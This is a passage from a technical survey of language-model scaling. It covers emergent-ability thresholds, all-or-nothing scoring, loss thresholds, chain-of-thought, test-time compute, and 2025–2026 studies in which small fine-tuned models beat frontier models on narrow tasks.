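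The two arithmetic thresholds differ by a factor of five, so 68 billion parameters can't be a general minimum for arithmetic. The case is even clearer for WiC, a word-sense task on which GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. The first model in the survey to beat chance was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Yet BERT, with a few hundred million, had already done much better than chance after fine-tuning on the full training set, so the threshold for WiC applies only to prompting.

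Wei and colleagues do not treat the thresholds as fixed. They point to 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Better training text may be the reason. Their list of abilities with thresholds also includes instruction tuning, at the 68 billion parameters found for FLAN, although T0 had already benefited from it at a smaller size.

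One reason some abilities might need a minimum size is that each token passes through a model's layers once, so a calculation with many consecutive steps may need at least a comparable number of layers. This applies only if the model has to answer immediately, because a model that writes down intermediate results can use them in later steps.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose that the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size. If an answer has k tokens and counts only when all of them are right, then

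accuracy ≈ p^k,

assuming that errors are independent. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Completely correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 80% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Going from 50% to 80% per token is a large improvement, but it hardly shows in the middle column, where going from 80% to 95% looks like a new ability suddenly appearing. The last column shows steady progress throughout.

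Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-answer scores jumped as model size increased, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. The researchers also generated more test problems, because a short test can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. With enough problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

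Across BIG-bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit.

The same reasoning explains only part of the jump in GPT-3's three-digit addition. If every answer had three independent digits, the cube root of each model's score would be its accuracy per digit. That accuracy would be 18% at 1.3 billion parameters, 21% at 6.7 billion, 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. It rises more gradually than the score for whole answers, but it still doubles between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters after barely changing between 1.3 and 6.7 billion. The calculation is rough because carrying makes the digits depend on each other and one token can contain several digits.

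The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises other objections. It points out that some tasks show jumps even with continuous measures. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-bench for jumps, which roughly divides the total rise in scores by the median step. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85/10, or 8.5. An even rise would give 3, so the formula barely registers the jump from 20% to 90%.

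All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes the right choice, because the measure that matters in practice may itself be discontinuous, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so for someone who needs correct sums, the ability appears late and suddenly, even if the progress behind it is gradual. The dispute is still open, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, reports both positions.

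### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Parameter count may also be the wrong quantity to plot scores against. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, instead used pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, for different lengths of time, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

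On eight of the datasets, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, scores improved steadily from the start of training. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese collection called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The threshold was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

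The 1.5-billion-parameter model could cross this threshold because Du and colleagues trained it on 3 trillion tokens, ten times as many as GPT-3. By the 6ND rule, its training took 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs. In the earlier survey, the models that failed on MMLU had used about 10²² FLOPs or less. The number of parameters needed therefore fell a lot, but there is no sign that the training compute needed also fell. Consistent with this, the smaller models that Du and colleagues trained on at most 500 billion tokens used no more than 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs each, and all of them stayed close to chance on these four datasets.

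A threshold in loss still implies a minimum size, though a lower one. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, more text reduces only the last term. If an ability requires a loss below η, the number of parameters must satisfy

N > (A / (η − E))^(1/α),

even with unlimited training text. A threshold measured on models that all saw 300 billion tokens will be higher than this.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the jumps on MMLU and C-Eval came from all-or-nothing scoring. One of their continuous measures was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. Giving each of four options 25% yields 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A confident wrong answer scores close to 2, so a model can improve to 0.75 just by guessing less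 confidently. The Brier scores fell early in training, but they were no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but some of that smooth improvement could also have come from less confident guessing.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in a much simpler recall task. Larger models learned the task from fewer training examples, but models of different sizes mostly changed their behaviour at the same loss, except for the smallest model in one case.

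Loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so the value of 2.2 cannot be applied to another developer's model.

### Fine-tuning moves the threshold

The thresholds so far come from models that received examples in a prompt. Snell and colleagues looked at what happens to them after fine-tuning. They used OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and tested copies saved at many points during pretraining. They described the scores on each task with a simple function of the loss L:

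score = a × max(E − L, 0) + b.

Here b is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, and a is the slope after that threshold.

Fine-tuning raised E on both MMLU and GSM8K, so weaker models could do the task, and more fine-tuning examples raised it further. At equal loss, the shift was the same for all three model sizes. PET's success on RTE, where the smaller GPT-3 models stayed near chance, is consistent with this, although ALBERT's long pretraining also helped PET.

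Because the shift is regular, it can be used to predict the threshold to some extent. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned only the 3-billion-parameter model, which was at or near chance when prompted, on different amounts of data. They then extrapolated down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. For MMLU and GSM8K, this located the threshold using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. Two other tasks required models trained with about half that compute.

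They also tried APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, of which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16%. They predicted that prompting would start to work at about 325 billion parameters, but there was no larger LLaMA 2 to test this on.

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning may help a model learn a new ability faster, or it may bring out one that pretraining had already produced. In the second case, a small model that fails when prompted could already have much of what it needs for the task.

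### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning in writing is a good test case because it seemed to need an especially large model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved mathematics problems in the prompt, with their intermediate steps. The model then wrote its own steps before answering a new problem. On GSM8K, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models.

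Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, and it made most models below 10 billion worse. The smaller models wrote fluent reasoning steps that made no sense, or never reached an answer. In one problem, the model has to work out how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. PaLM with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. With 540 billion, it converted the length to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8.

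The gain depended on the content of the steps, not just on producing more tokens. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, or gave its reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no steps. Small models got the content of the steps wrong.

By 2022, there was already evidence that training could lower this threshold. In an experiment included in the survey of emergent abilities, Google researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate results of eight-digit additions, which helped models with as few as 40 million parameters. Prompting LaMDA to write out its steps on mathematics word problems helped only at 68 billion parameters or more. The two figures are not directly comparable because word problems are harder than addition, but the 1,700-fold difference is large enough to take seriously.

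Developers later trained models to reason on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program rewards the correct ones. (It also rewards the right format, which the following example ignores.) The program then compares each reward r with the other rewards for the same question:

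advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones get −0.58. Training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely and the reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

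DeepSeek started from a large pretrained model that solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning alone raised that share to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's solutions became much longer, and it began to check and revise its own work.

DeepSeek then distilled this ability into smaller models with 1.5 billion parameters or more. The distilled models reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Distillation gives a small model finished solutions to imitate, so it does not have to discover them by trial and error.

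By 2026, even the original method of prompting for steps worked on small models. Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, tested models that answer questions about images. They asked each model either to answer directly or to think step by step first, without any extra training. These are accuracies for some of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Mathematics (WeMath), direct | With steps | Logic (LogicVista), direct | With steps | Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA), direct | With steps |
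|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 35.5 | 55.9 | 32.6 | 38.0 | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 58.2 | 71.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 71.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 57.8 | 74.4 | 40.6 | 55.1 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 66.0 | 79.4 | 44.4 | 66.5 | 77.3 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 58.3 | 65.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 70.2 | 65.9 |

The 4-billion-parameter model with written steps beats the 32-billion-parameter model answering directly, in both mathematics and logic. The larger model also gains from the steps, so it stays ahead when both use them. Sammani and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most, which holds for the 2-billion-parameter model in mathematics but not in logic, where it gains only 5 points and the largest model gains 22. The steps mostly reduce performance on everyday scenes, where the difficulty is seeing rather than reasoning.

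The last row is the best evidence that size does not decide whether steps help. Qwen2.5-VL, from the previous generation, has 7 billion parameters and gains 7 points in mathematics but loses a point in logic. The newer model has 4 billion parameters and gains 13 and 17 points, respectively. Developers probably trained newer models on more written reasoning.

### More computation in place of more parameters

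The smaller model takes longer to answer when it reasons in writing. On the same type of chip, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL took 5.9 seconds per question with written steps, while the 32-billion-parameter version took 0.2 seconds to answer directly. A fair comparison with a larger model has to include test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses while answering.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times its size. The larger model answered each question once. The smaller one either revised its answer repeatedly or produced many attempts, and a second model scored each step of those attempts to choose among them. The researchers had to train the smaller model specifically to revise its answers.

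How many extra tokens the smaller model may use follows from the compute rules. Suppose it has N parameters, trains on D tokens and will generate G tokens for its users. Training costs 6ND FLOPs and answering costs 2NG. A model M times as large multiplies both costs by M. If the smaller model generates k times as many tokens, the totals are equal when

6ND + 2NGk = M(6ND + 2NG), so k = M + 3(M − 1) D/G.

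For M = 14, the three levels of use that Snell and colleagues considered work out as follows:

| Tokens generated for each training token (G/D) | Extra tokens allowed for the smaller model (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times as many |
| 0.79 | 63 times as many |
| 22 | 16 times as many |

A rarely used model has a large budget because not training the larger model saves so much. With heavy use, answering takes most of the resources, and the budget shrinks towards 14.

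On competition problems from the MATH dataset, a smaller model given extra compute at inference did better than a larger model on easy and medium questions, especially with light use. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions and with heavy use. Snell and colleagues conclude that inference compute and pretraining compute are not interchangeable one for one.

Difficulty matters because repeated attempts can make an unreliable ability dependable, but making up for one that is almost absent takes a very large number of them. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, 63 independent attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, even 258 attempts have only a 2.5% chance.

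The comparison also leaves out the computation used to estimate how difficult each question was for the model, and the best way to use the extra tokens depended on that difficulty. Snell and colleagues estimated it from 2,048 attempts at each question, about eight times as many as the largest budget would allow.

Later results on similar problems are even more favourable to small models. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems after the researchers tuned the search method. But the 1 billion parameters don't include the separate model that scored the smaller model's reasoning, and the best method depended on the scoring model. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, likewise found that no method was best for all eight models they tested,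 which had between 7 and 235 billion parameters.

### The cost of choosing among answers

Most of these comparisons involve mathematics, and few count the cost of choosing the final answer. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the cost of every model call on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and agent work. They compared five cheap models with Anthropic's more expensive Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each task once. One of the five cheap models has about 120 billion parameters, so the study tests price more than size.

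DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the best of the cheap models overall. The table gives its accuracy and average cost per task, first with a single attempt and then with the best-performing use of extra computation.

| Tasks | Opus 5.5, one attempt | Flash, one attempt | Flash, extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (60) | 95.0%, $0.103 | 76.7%, $0.051 | 86.7%, $0.176 |
| Programming (100) | 93.0%, $0.028 | 99.0%, $0.013 | 99.0%, $0.027 |
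| Multi-step tasks in apps (160) | 92.5%, $0.097 | 48.7%, $0.020 | 51.2%, $0.020 |
| Command-line tasks (30) | 43.3%, $1.930 | 10.0%, $0.307 | 10.0%, $0.363 |

In mathematics, extra computation closes about half of the gap between Flash and Opus, but Flash then costs more than Opus and is still less accurate. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is half the regular price, Flash would be slightly cheaper than Opus. In programming, Flash reaches 99% without extra computation. Opus scored lower because a software library was missing, and it also reached 99% once Yang and colleagues supplied the library.

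Across all five models, the programming results depended heavily on how the final answer was chosen. Each model wrote three programs per task and then picked one, which gave a correct submission in 376 of 500 cases. At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 cases, so in 81 cases the model wrote a correct program but didn't submit it, mostly because it failed to return a usable choice. Running the programs on the examples in the task description and keeping the one that passed the most gave 453 correct submissions, at 12 to 49% lower cost. Mathematics problems have no such examples, but a simple vote among three answers was also cheaper than letting the model choose and did almost as well, with 182 of 292 correct compared with 186.

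Agent tasks allow neither approach, because actions in an app change its state and the model can't discard a bad attempt. Yang and colleagues let the models compare several plans before acting, or review their progress after every two steps. Neither method raised the average score, and regular reviews reduced Flash's successes in the app tasks from 78 to 55 out of 160. Two of the other models usually failed to produce a usable plan or choose between plans, so their results are weak evidence about whether comparing plans would help. Flash could follow the procedure and solved four more tasks when it compared plans, but Opus still solved 66 more than Flash did.

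## Small tuned models against frontier models in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, fine-tuned models with less than a billion parameters still beat frontier models on some language tasks. In 2020, PET and GPT-3 both worked from 32 labelled examples per task, but in most of the newer studies, the small model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, while the frontier model gets instructions and at most a few examples. These studies are therefore weak evidence about few-shot learning, but better evidence of how far a large training set can make up for a smaller model, and on which tasks.

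### Relation extraction

In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested how well models name the relation between two marked names in a sentence. For "Headley graduated from Northrop High School", the answer would be "educatedAt". They fine-tuned five models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 examples each, using one consumer graphics card. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the sentence and the list of allowed relations, but no solved examples. Both ran at default settings, which for GPT-5.4 means no written reasoning.

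The table gives F1 scores on seven datasets of news, web and encyclopedia text. The Qwen model had two solved examples in its prompt and the Llama model had none. Both models were trained on all seven datasets together, while a separate copy of RoBERTa was tuned for each dataset.

| Dataset | Relations to choose from | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | RoBERTa, 125 million | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
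|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 268 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 68.4 | 54.7 |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 72.4 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 55.9 | 52.3 |
| TACRED | 41 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.5 | 53.1 | 44.5 |
| NYT11 | 24 | 79.2 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| SemEval | 9 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 71.0 | 70.9 |
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| GIDS | 4 | 88.3 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 79.1 | 79.9 |
| Average | | 82.8 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 69.3 | 66.2 |

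The 0.5-billion-parameter model leads GPT-5.4 by 13.5 points on average, which Christou and Tsoumakas credit to training on the task. RoBERTa, from the same generation as the models Schick and Schütze used, does just as well, so progress in small models since 2020 can't explain the lead.

The training teaches the models, among other things, which labels each dataset uses. The lead over GPT-5.4 is 22 points on REBEL, which has the most relations, and under 10 on the two datasets with the fewest. A long list of relations contains near-synonyms, and only the training examples show which one the dataset uses in a given case. Even the tuned models sometimes chose the wrong label, as when one answered "inception", a label from another dataset, where TACRED uses "org:founded". The scoring accepts only the exact label, so GPT-5.4 may also have lost points for answers that a reader would consider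 right.

Results on literary text show that the source of the labels can matter a lot. On a dataset of biographical sentences labelled by humans, the best small model scored 91.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 83.2. On a dataset of passages from novels labelled by GPT-4o, the small model scored 74.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 32.4. The small model had trained on thousands of GPT-4o's labelling decisions, including labels it had invented. Removing the invented labels from the scoring raised GPT-5.4 only to 44.0, so they explain little of the gap. But scores on this dataset still measure agreement with GPT-4o as well as understanding of novels.

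### Two examples in the prompt of a tuned model

Christou and Tsoumakas also fine-tuned each model both with and without two solved examples in every prompt. When each version was tested with the same kind of prompt it was trained on, the examples added 14 to 21 points for the 360-million-parameter model and under 2 on average for the 3-billion-parameter models. In the GPT-3 series, by contrast, larger models gained more from examples on SuperGLUE.

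To find out whether the benefit came during training or at the time of answering, they took models trained with examples and tested them without any. These averages leave out two settings in which a 3-billion-parameter model failed completely or almost completely without examples:

| Examples in training | Examples in the test | Under 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
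| None | None | 64.7 | 81.7 |
| Two | None | 37.3 | 67.9 |
| Two | Two | 77.8 | 82.3 |

Training with examples made the models worse when the examples were missing, so the whole gain comes from having examples in the prompt when the model answers. The smallest models had come to depend on the examples, possibly because they were trained on several datasets with different names for similar relations, and two solved examples show which names apply. The unfamiliar prompt format may also explain some of the drop in the middle row.

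### How tuning absorbs a prompt

Fine-tuning can also replace a long set of instructions. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes a system at Preply, a language tutoring company, that tracks which points of English grammar a learner has mastered. The model receives something the learner said and a corrected version. It must list which of 34 grammar concepts the learner attempted, and for each one copy the learner's exact words, judge whether the use was correct and explain any mistake. For "Yesterday I go home", it might return the past simple, the word "go", "incorrect" and a sentence about past tenses.

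Preply first used GPT-5.4 with a 3,810-token prompt that defined all the concepts and covered special cases with rules and examples. Every request had to include the whole prompt. Preply then replaced GPT-5.4 with a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and a 375-token prompt that contains little more than the concept names and the output format.

The short prompt leaves out most of the rules, but the training answers follow them. Suppose a rule requires the copied words for a past continuous to include "was" as well as the verb. Without that rule in the prompt, the model will often copy only the verb at first. Each such error raises the training loss, and training reduces the loss by changing the parameters so that the model includes "was" without the instruction. After enough examples, the parameters contain the rules that the long prompt used to supply.

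Celikik and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. For each parameter matrix W, the tuned model uses

W′ = W + cBA,

where c is a constant, B has only r columns and A has only r rows. Training changes only A and B. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and r is 128, they contain 256,000 numbers instead of a million. Celikik and colleagues chose r = 128 for the small model to leave enough room for the rules. A 4-billion-parameter comparison model, which kept the long prompt, had r = 16.

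The test set was 689 learner utterances labelled by two people, with a third settling disagreements. Precision is the share of the model's annotations that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct annotations that the model found. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those in the row above.

| What has to match | GPT-5.4, precision / recall | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion, tuned |
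|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 82.3 / 76.4 | 87.7 / 89.7 | 91.7 / 94.4 |
| Concept and exact words | 73.2 / 67.9 | 79.6 / 81.4 | 86.9 / 89.4 |
| Concept, words and correctness | 67.8 / 62.9 | 74.4 / 76.0 | 82.7 / 85.2 |

The tuned model led on every measure, and results on a second set of 2,977 utterances were similar. The 4-billion-parameter model with the long prompt scored slightly lower than the smaller model with the short prompt, so the short prompt apparently did not reduce performance, although the two models had different training settings. Without tuning, the 0.8-billion-parameter model found almost nothing and mostly failed to produce readable output.

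The small model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in recall roughly doubles when the exact words must match, and which words to copy is largely a matter of convention. Celikik and colleagues tested the small model on 200 sentences that GPT-5.5 had written and labelled under slightly different rules for the copied words. The F1 score for exact words fell from 87.6 to 62.9, while a looser score that required only half the characters to overlap barely changed. The model had learned one convention and couldn't adapt to another. With a prompted model, Preply could at least try rewriting the rule in the prompt.

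The small tuned model's lead also depends on which frontier model it is compared with. Without any training on the task, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 60% of the gap in recall between GPT-5.4 and the tuned model on the strictest measure. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the lead may have shrunk further.

The tuned model had no advantage at writing explanations. Human reviewers accepted about 95% of the explanations from each Qwen model and from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 had judged the same explanations first and accepted 99% of GPT-5.4's and 94% of the small model's, which suggests a bias towards related models.

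### Training labels from a larger model

GPT-5.4 also produced the training data for the grammar model, so it is surprising that the smaller model beat it. In the first attempt, Celikik and colleagues trained the 0.8-billion-parameter model on GPT-5.4's original annotations, and it scored well below GPT-5.4 on the strictest measure, with a precision of 56.6 and a recall of 44.5.

The deployed model was trained on about 187,000 utterances from two sources, and for both, GPT-5.4 had an easier task than the one the finished product performs. For the first source, GPT-5.4 reviewed its own annotations of real utterances one at a time, using hints from grammar software and a list of the differences between each utterance and its correction. A program then removed annotations that broke the rules. The second source reversed the task. A program chose a sequence of concepts and which ones the learner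 should get wrong, and GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence to match. Writing a sentence with a specified mistake is probably easier than finding every grammar point in someone else's sentence, and the program could select rare concepts and mistakes more often.

A small model can therefore outperform its teacher if the teacher works under better conditions when generating the training data than when answering users. But the small model still depends on the teacher. At Preply, a language model also writes the corrected sentence before the small model receives it, and GPT-5.4 takes over when the small model's output fails a check.

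A small model can also learn from a teacher that isn't a language model. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes a compact model trained on the knowledge of a specialised chess system. It competes with frontier models many times its size on chess puzzles and uses about a hundredth as many tokens. This approach only works in areas where a specialised system already exists.

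### Choosing tools for an agent

In the next case, the small model was trained with the large model as its teacher and compared against it. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that can call on thousands of tools, such as flight search or hotel booking. The tool descriptions don't all fit into the model's input, so the model first divides the request into steps. A keyword search finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one.

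They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 21,000 requests. The models first imitated plans and reasoning written by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning followed, with separate rewards for planning and choosing. The reward for a plan is the F1 score of two quantities:

precision = steps matched to a needed tool / all steps,

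recall = (1/N) Σ 1/ρ.

N is the number of tools the request needs, the sum runs over the matched steps, and ρ is the needed tool's rank in that step's search results. Suppose a request needs a flight tool and a hotel tool, and the model plans three steps. The first search ranks the flight tool first, the second ranks the hotel tool second, and the third finds neither. Precision is 2/3, recall is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, and the reward is 0.71. Dropping the third step would raise the reward to 0.86, and a better description of the hotel step could then raise it to 1.

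A test request counts as a success only if the model chooses exactly the right set of tools. All training data came from the dataset in the first row, so the other rows show how well the skill transfers. Each of Maverick's scores is from the best of several prompting methods on that dataset.

| Dataset | Qwen3 8B, untuned | Qwen3 1.7B, tuned | Qwen3 8B, tuned | Llama 4 Maverick, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
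| ToolBench G3 (training tools) | 20.5 | 37.6 | 41.5 | 30.6 |
| ToolBench G2 (mostly new tools) | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Gorilla (one tool per request) | 8.0 | 21.2 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| CRAFT (one tool per request) | 53.4 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 47.9 |
| TaskBench (several tools, new areas) | 55.3 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 80.6 |

The tuned models beat Maverick on four of the five datasets, so they learned more than a fixed list of tools. On TaskBench, Maverick did best with a method that skips the planning step. Zhou and colleagues conclude that matching a tool's description to a step transfers more easily than planning, which takes some knowledge of the domain.

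Maverick is a weaker baseline than GPT-5.6 Sol, since Meta released it in April 2025. It also wasn't trained on answers like those in the key, and the scoring counts an unnecessary tool as a failure, just like a missing one. Zhou and colleagues had used Maverick to remove tools from the key that the request didn't clearly call for, and the Qwen models were trained on answers filtered in the same way.

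Maverick's written reasoning helped, but the 8-billion-parameter model still beat Maverick without it, scoring 35.7% against 30.6% after reinforcement learning alone. But Maverick had contributed to that training too, through the filtered answers.

### What a specialist loses

Choosing from new tools is still the same task, but tuning can make a model worse at a different task. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) compared ways of tuning 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters for customer support. They used eight datasets, half of them from the telephone company Dialpad, with 74,000 training examples in total. They scored written answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer.

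Tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to write chatbot replies lowered its score from 49.0 to 18.1 on answering questions from help pages and from 38.2 to 14.4 on summarising conversations. A model tuned to output only a label for the outcome of a call scored below 5 on every writing task.

Tuning a model on one task after another caused similar damage. A model tuned to recognise what a customer wants had 99.5% accuracy, but only 25.9% after further tuning on three other tasks. With LoRA, its accuracy fell only to 78.6%. Training on all the tasks together mostly avoided the problem. A single 8-billion-parameter model averaged 58.1 on the four public datasets, compared with 58.6 for four separate specialist models.

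Another remedy, which needs no further training, is to average each parameter of a specialist with its value in the original model. When Laskar and colleagues did this with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, scores on other tasks rose by 7 points on the public datasets and 11 on Dialpad's, while scores on the specialist's own task fell by at most 3 points. The 0.6-billion-parameter model lost almost 10 points on its own task with Dialpad's data, so averaging works less well for very small models.

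Tuning can even make a model worse at the task it is meant for. On questions about help pages, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 49.0 to 39.6. This dataset had only 200 training examples, all simulated, while experts wrote the test questions. The small models' successes elsewhere depend on training data that closely resemble the test.

### Comparisons in which both models get the examples

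None of the studies of relation extraction, grammar or tool selection tuned the large model. Outside researchers may have had little choice with the closed models. In *When Smaller Models Win*, an article republished by O'Reilly, Rosenblat (2026) notes that many developers have discontinued their fine-tuning services, and refers to those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the past tense. Maverick's parameters are public, but Zhou and colleagues tested it only with prompts.

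Tuned models of different sizes offer a partial answer. Laskar and colleagues tuned three sizes of Qwen3.5 on the same data, one model for all the tasks in each group:

| Parameters | Dialpad tasks, untuned | Dialpad tasks, tuned | Public tasks, untuned | Public tasks, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 34.8 | 68.0 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| 4 billion | 42.2 | 68.3 | 49.3 | 56.8 |
| 9 billion | 48.9 | 69.6 | 51.9 | 58.3 |

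On Dialpad's tasks, the gap between the smallest and largest model shrinks from 14 points to less than 2. In relation extraction, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters did no better on the seven general datasets than the 0.5-billion version tuned the same way. If this pattern held at larger sizes, a tuned frontier model would be only slightly better than a tuned small one on these tasks. This is a guess, because neither series goes beyond 9 billion parameters.

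In-context learning allows a fairer comparison because both models can have the same examples. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to sort bank queries into 77 categories. Neither model was tuned for the task, but each prompt included labelled examples, up to the 5,390 that filled the models' 128,000-token input. The larger model was more accurate with small and medium numbers of examples. The smaller one caught up at the top of the range, where its accuracy reached 82.3%, partly because the larger model's accuracy fell with the longest prompt.

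The choice of examples affected the smaller model as much as their number. For each query, a program selected the most similar example from each category. These 77 examples gave 83.4% accuracy, slightly higher than the accuracy with 5,390 examples chosen at random.

Examples helped much less with open-ended tasks. On translation between English and German, 32 examples raised the larger model's scores by only two or three points, whereas on a set of science questions, four examples raised its accuracy from 38.8% to 93.7%, presumably by showing it what form of answer to give.

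Adding examples to a prompt can also lower performance. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter Llama's F1 score for classifying news articles, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 lower with two examples than at its best. The 8-billion-parameter model did worst with no examples. The test had only 200 articles, but with swings this large, comparing the models at a single number of examples can make either size look better.

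### Long and varied work

All the tasks on which small models win have short inputs, a fixed form of answer and thousands of similar training cases. The Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, consists of real freelance projects in many fields, which an AI agent has to complete from start to finish. A project counts as automated if the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

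The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). No small model appears in the Center for AI Safety's results or among the leading entries in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 long professional tasks on which the best model passes 45.9%.

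*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares somewhat smaller models with frontier models on 729 tasks in business software. Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) succeeded less often. Both are more than 30 times the size of Preply's grammar model, but neither was tuned for these tasks.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reports workers' ratings of how well AI models did tasks from many occupations. The lead of models with over 100 billion parameters over smaller ones shrank as tasks got longer. The study counts everything up to 100 billion parameters as small, so its results can't be assumed to hold for models with one or two billion. Still, they suggest that variety may be a bigger obstacle for small models than length.

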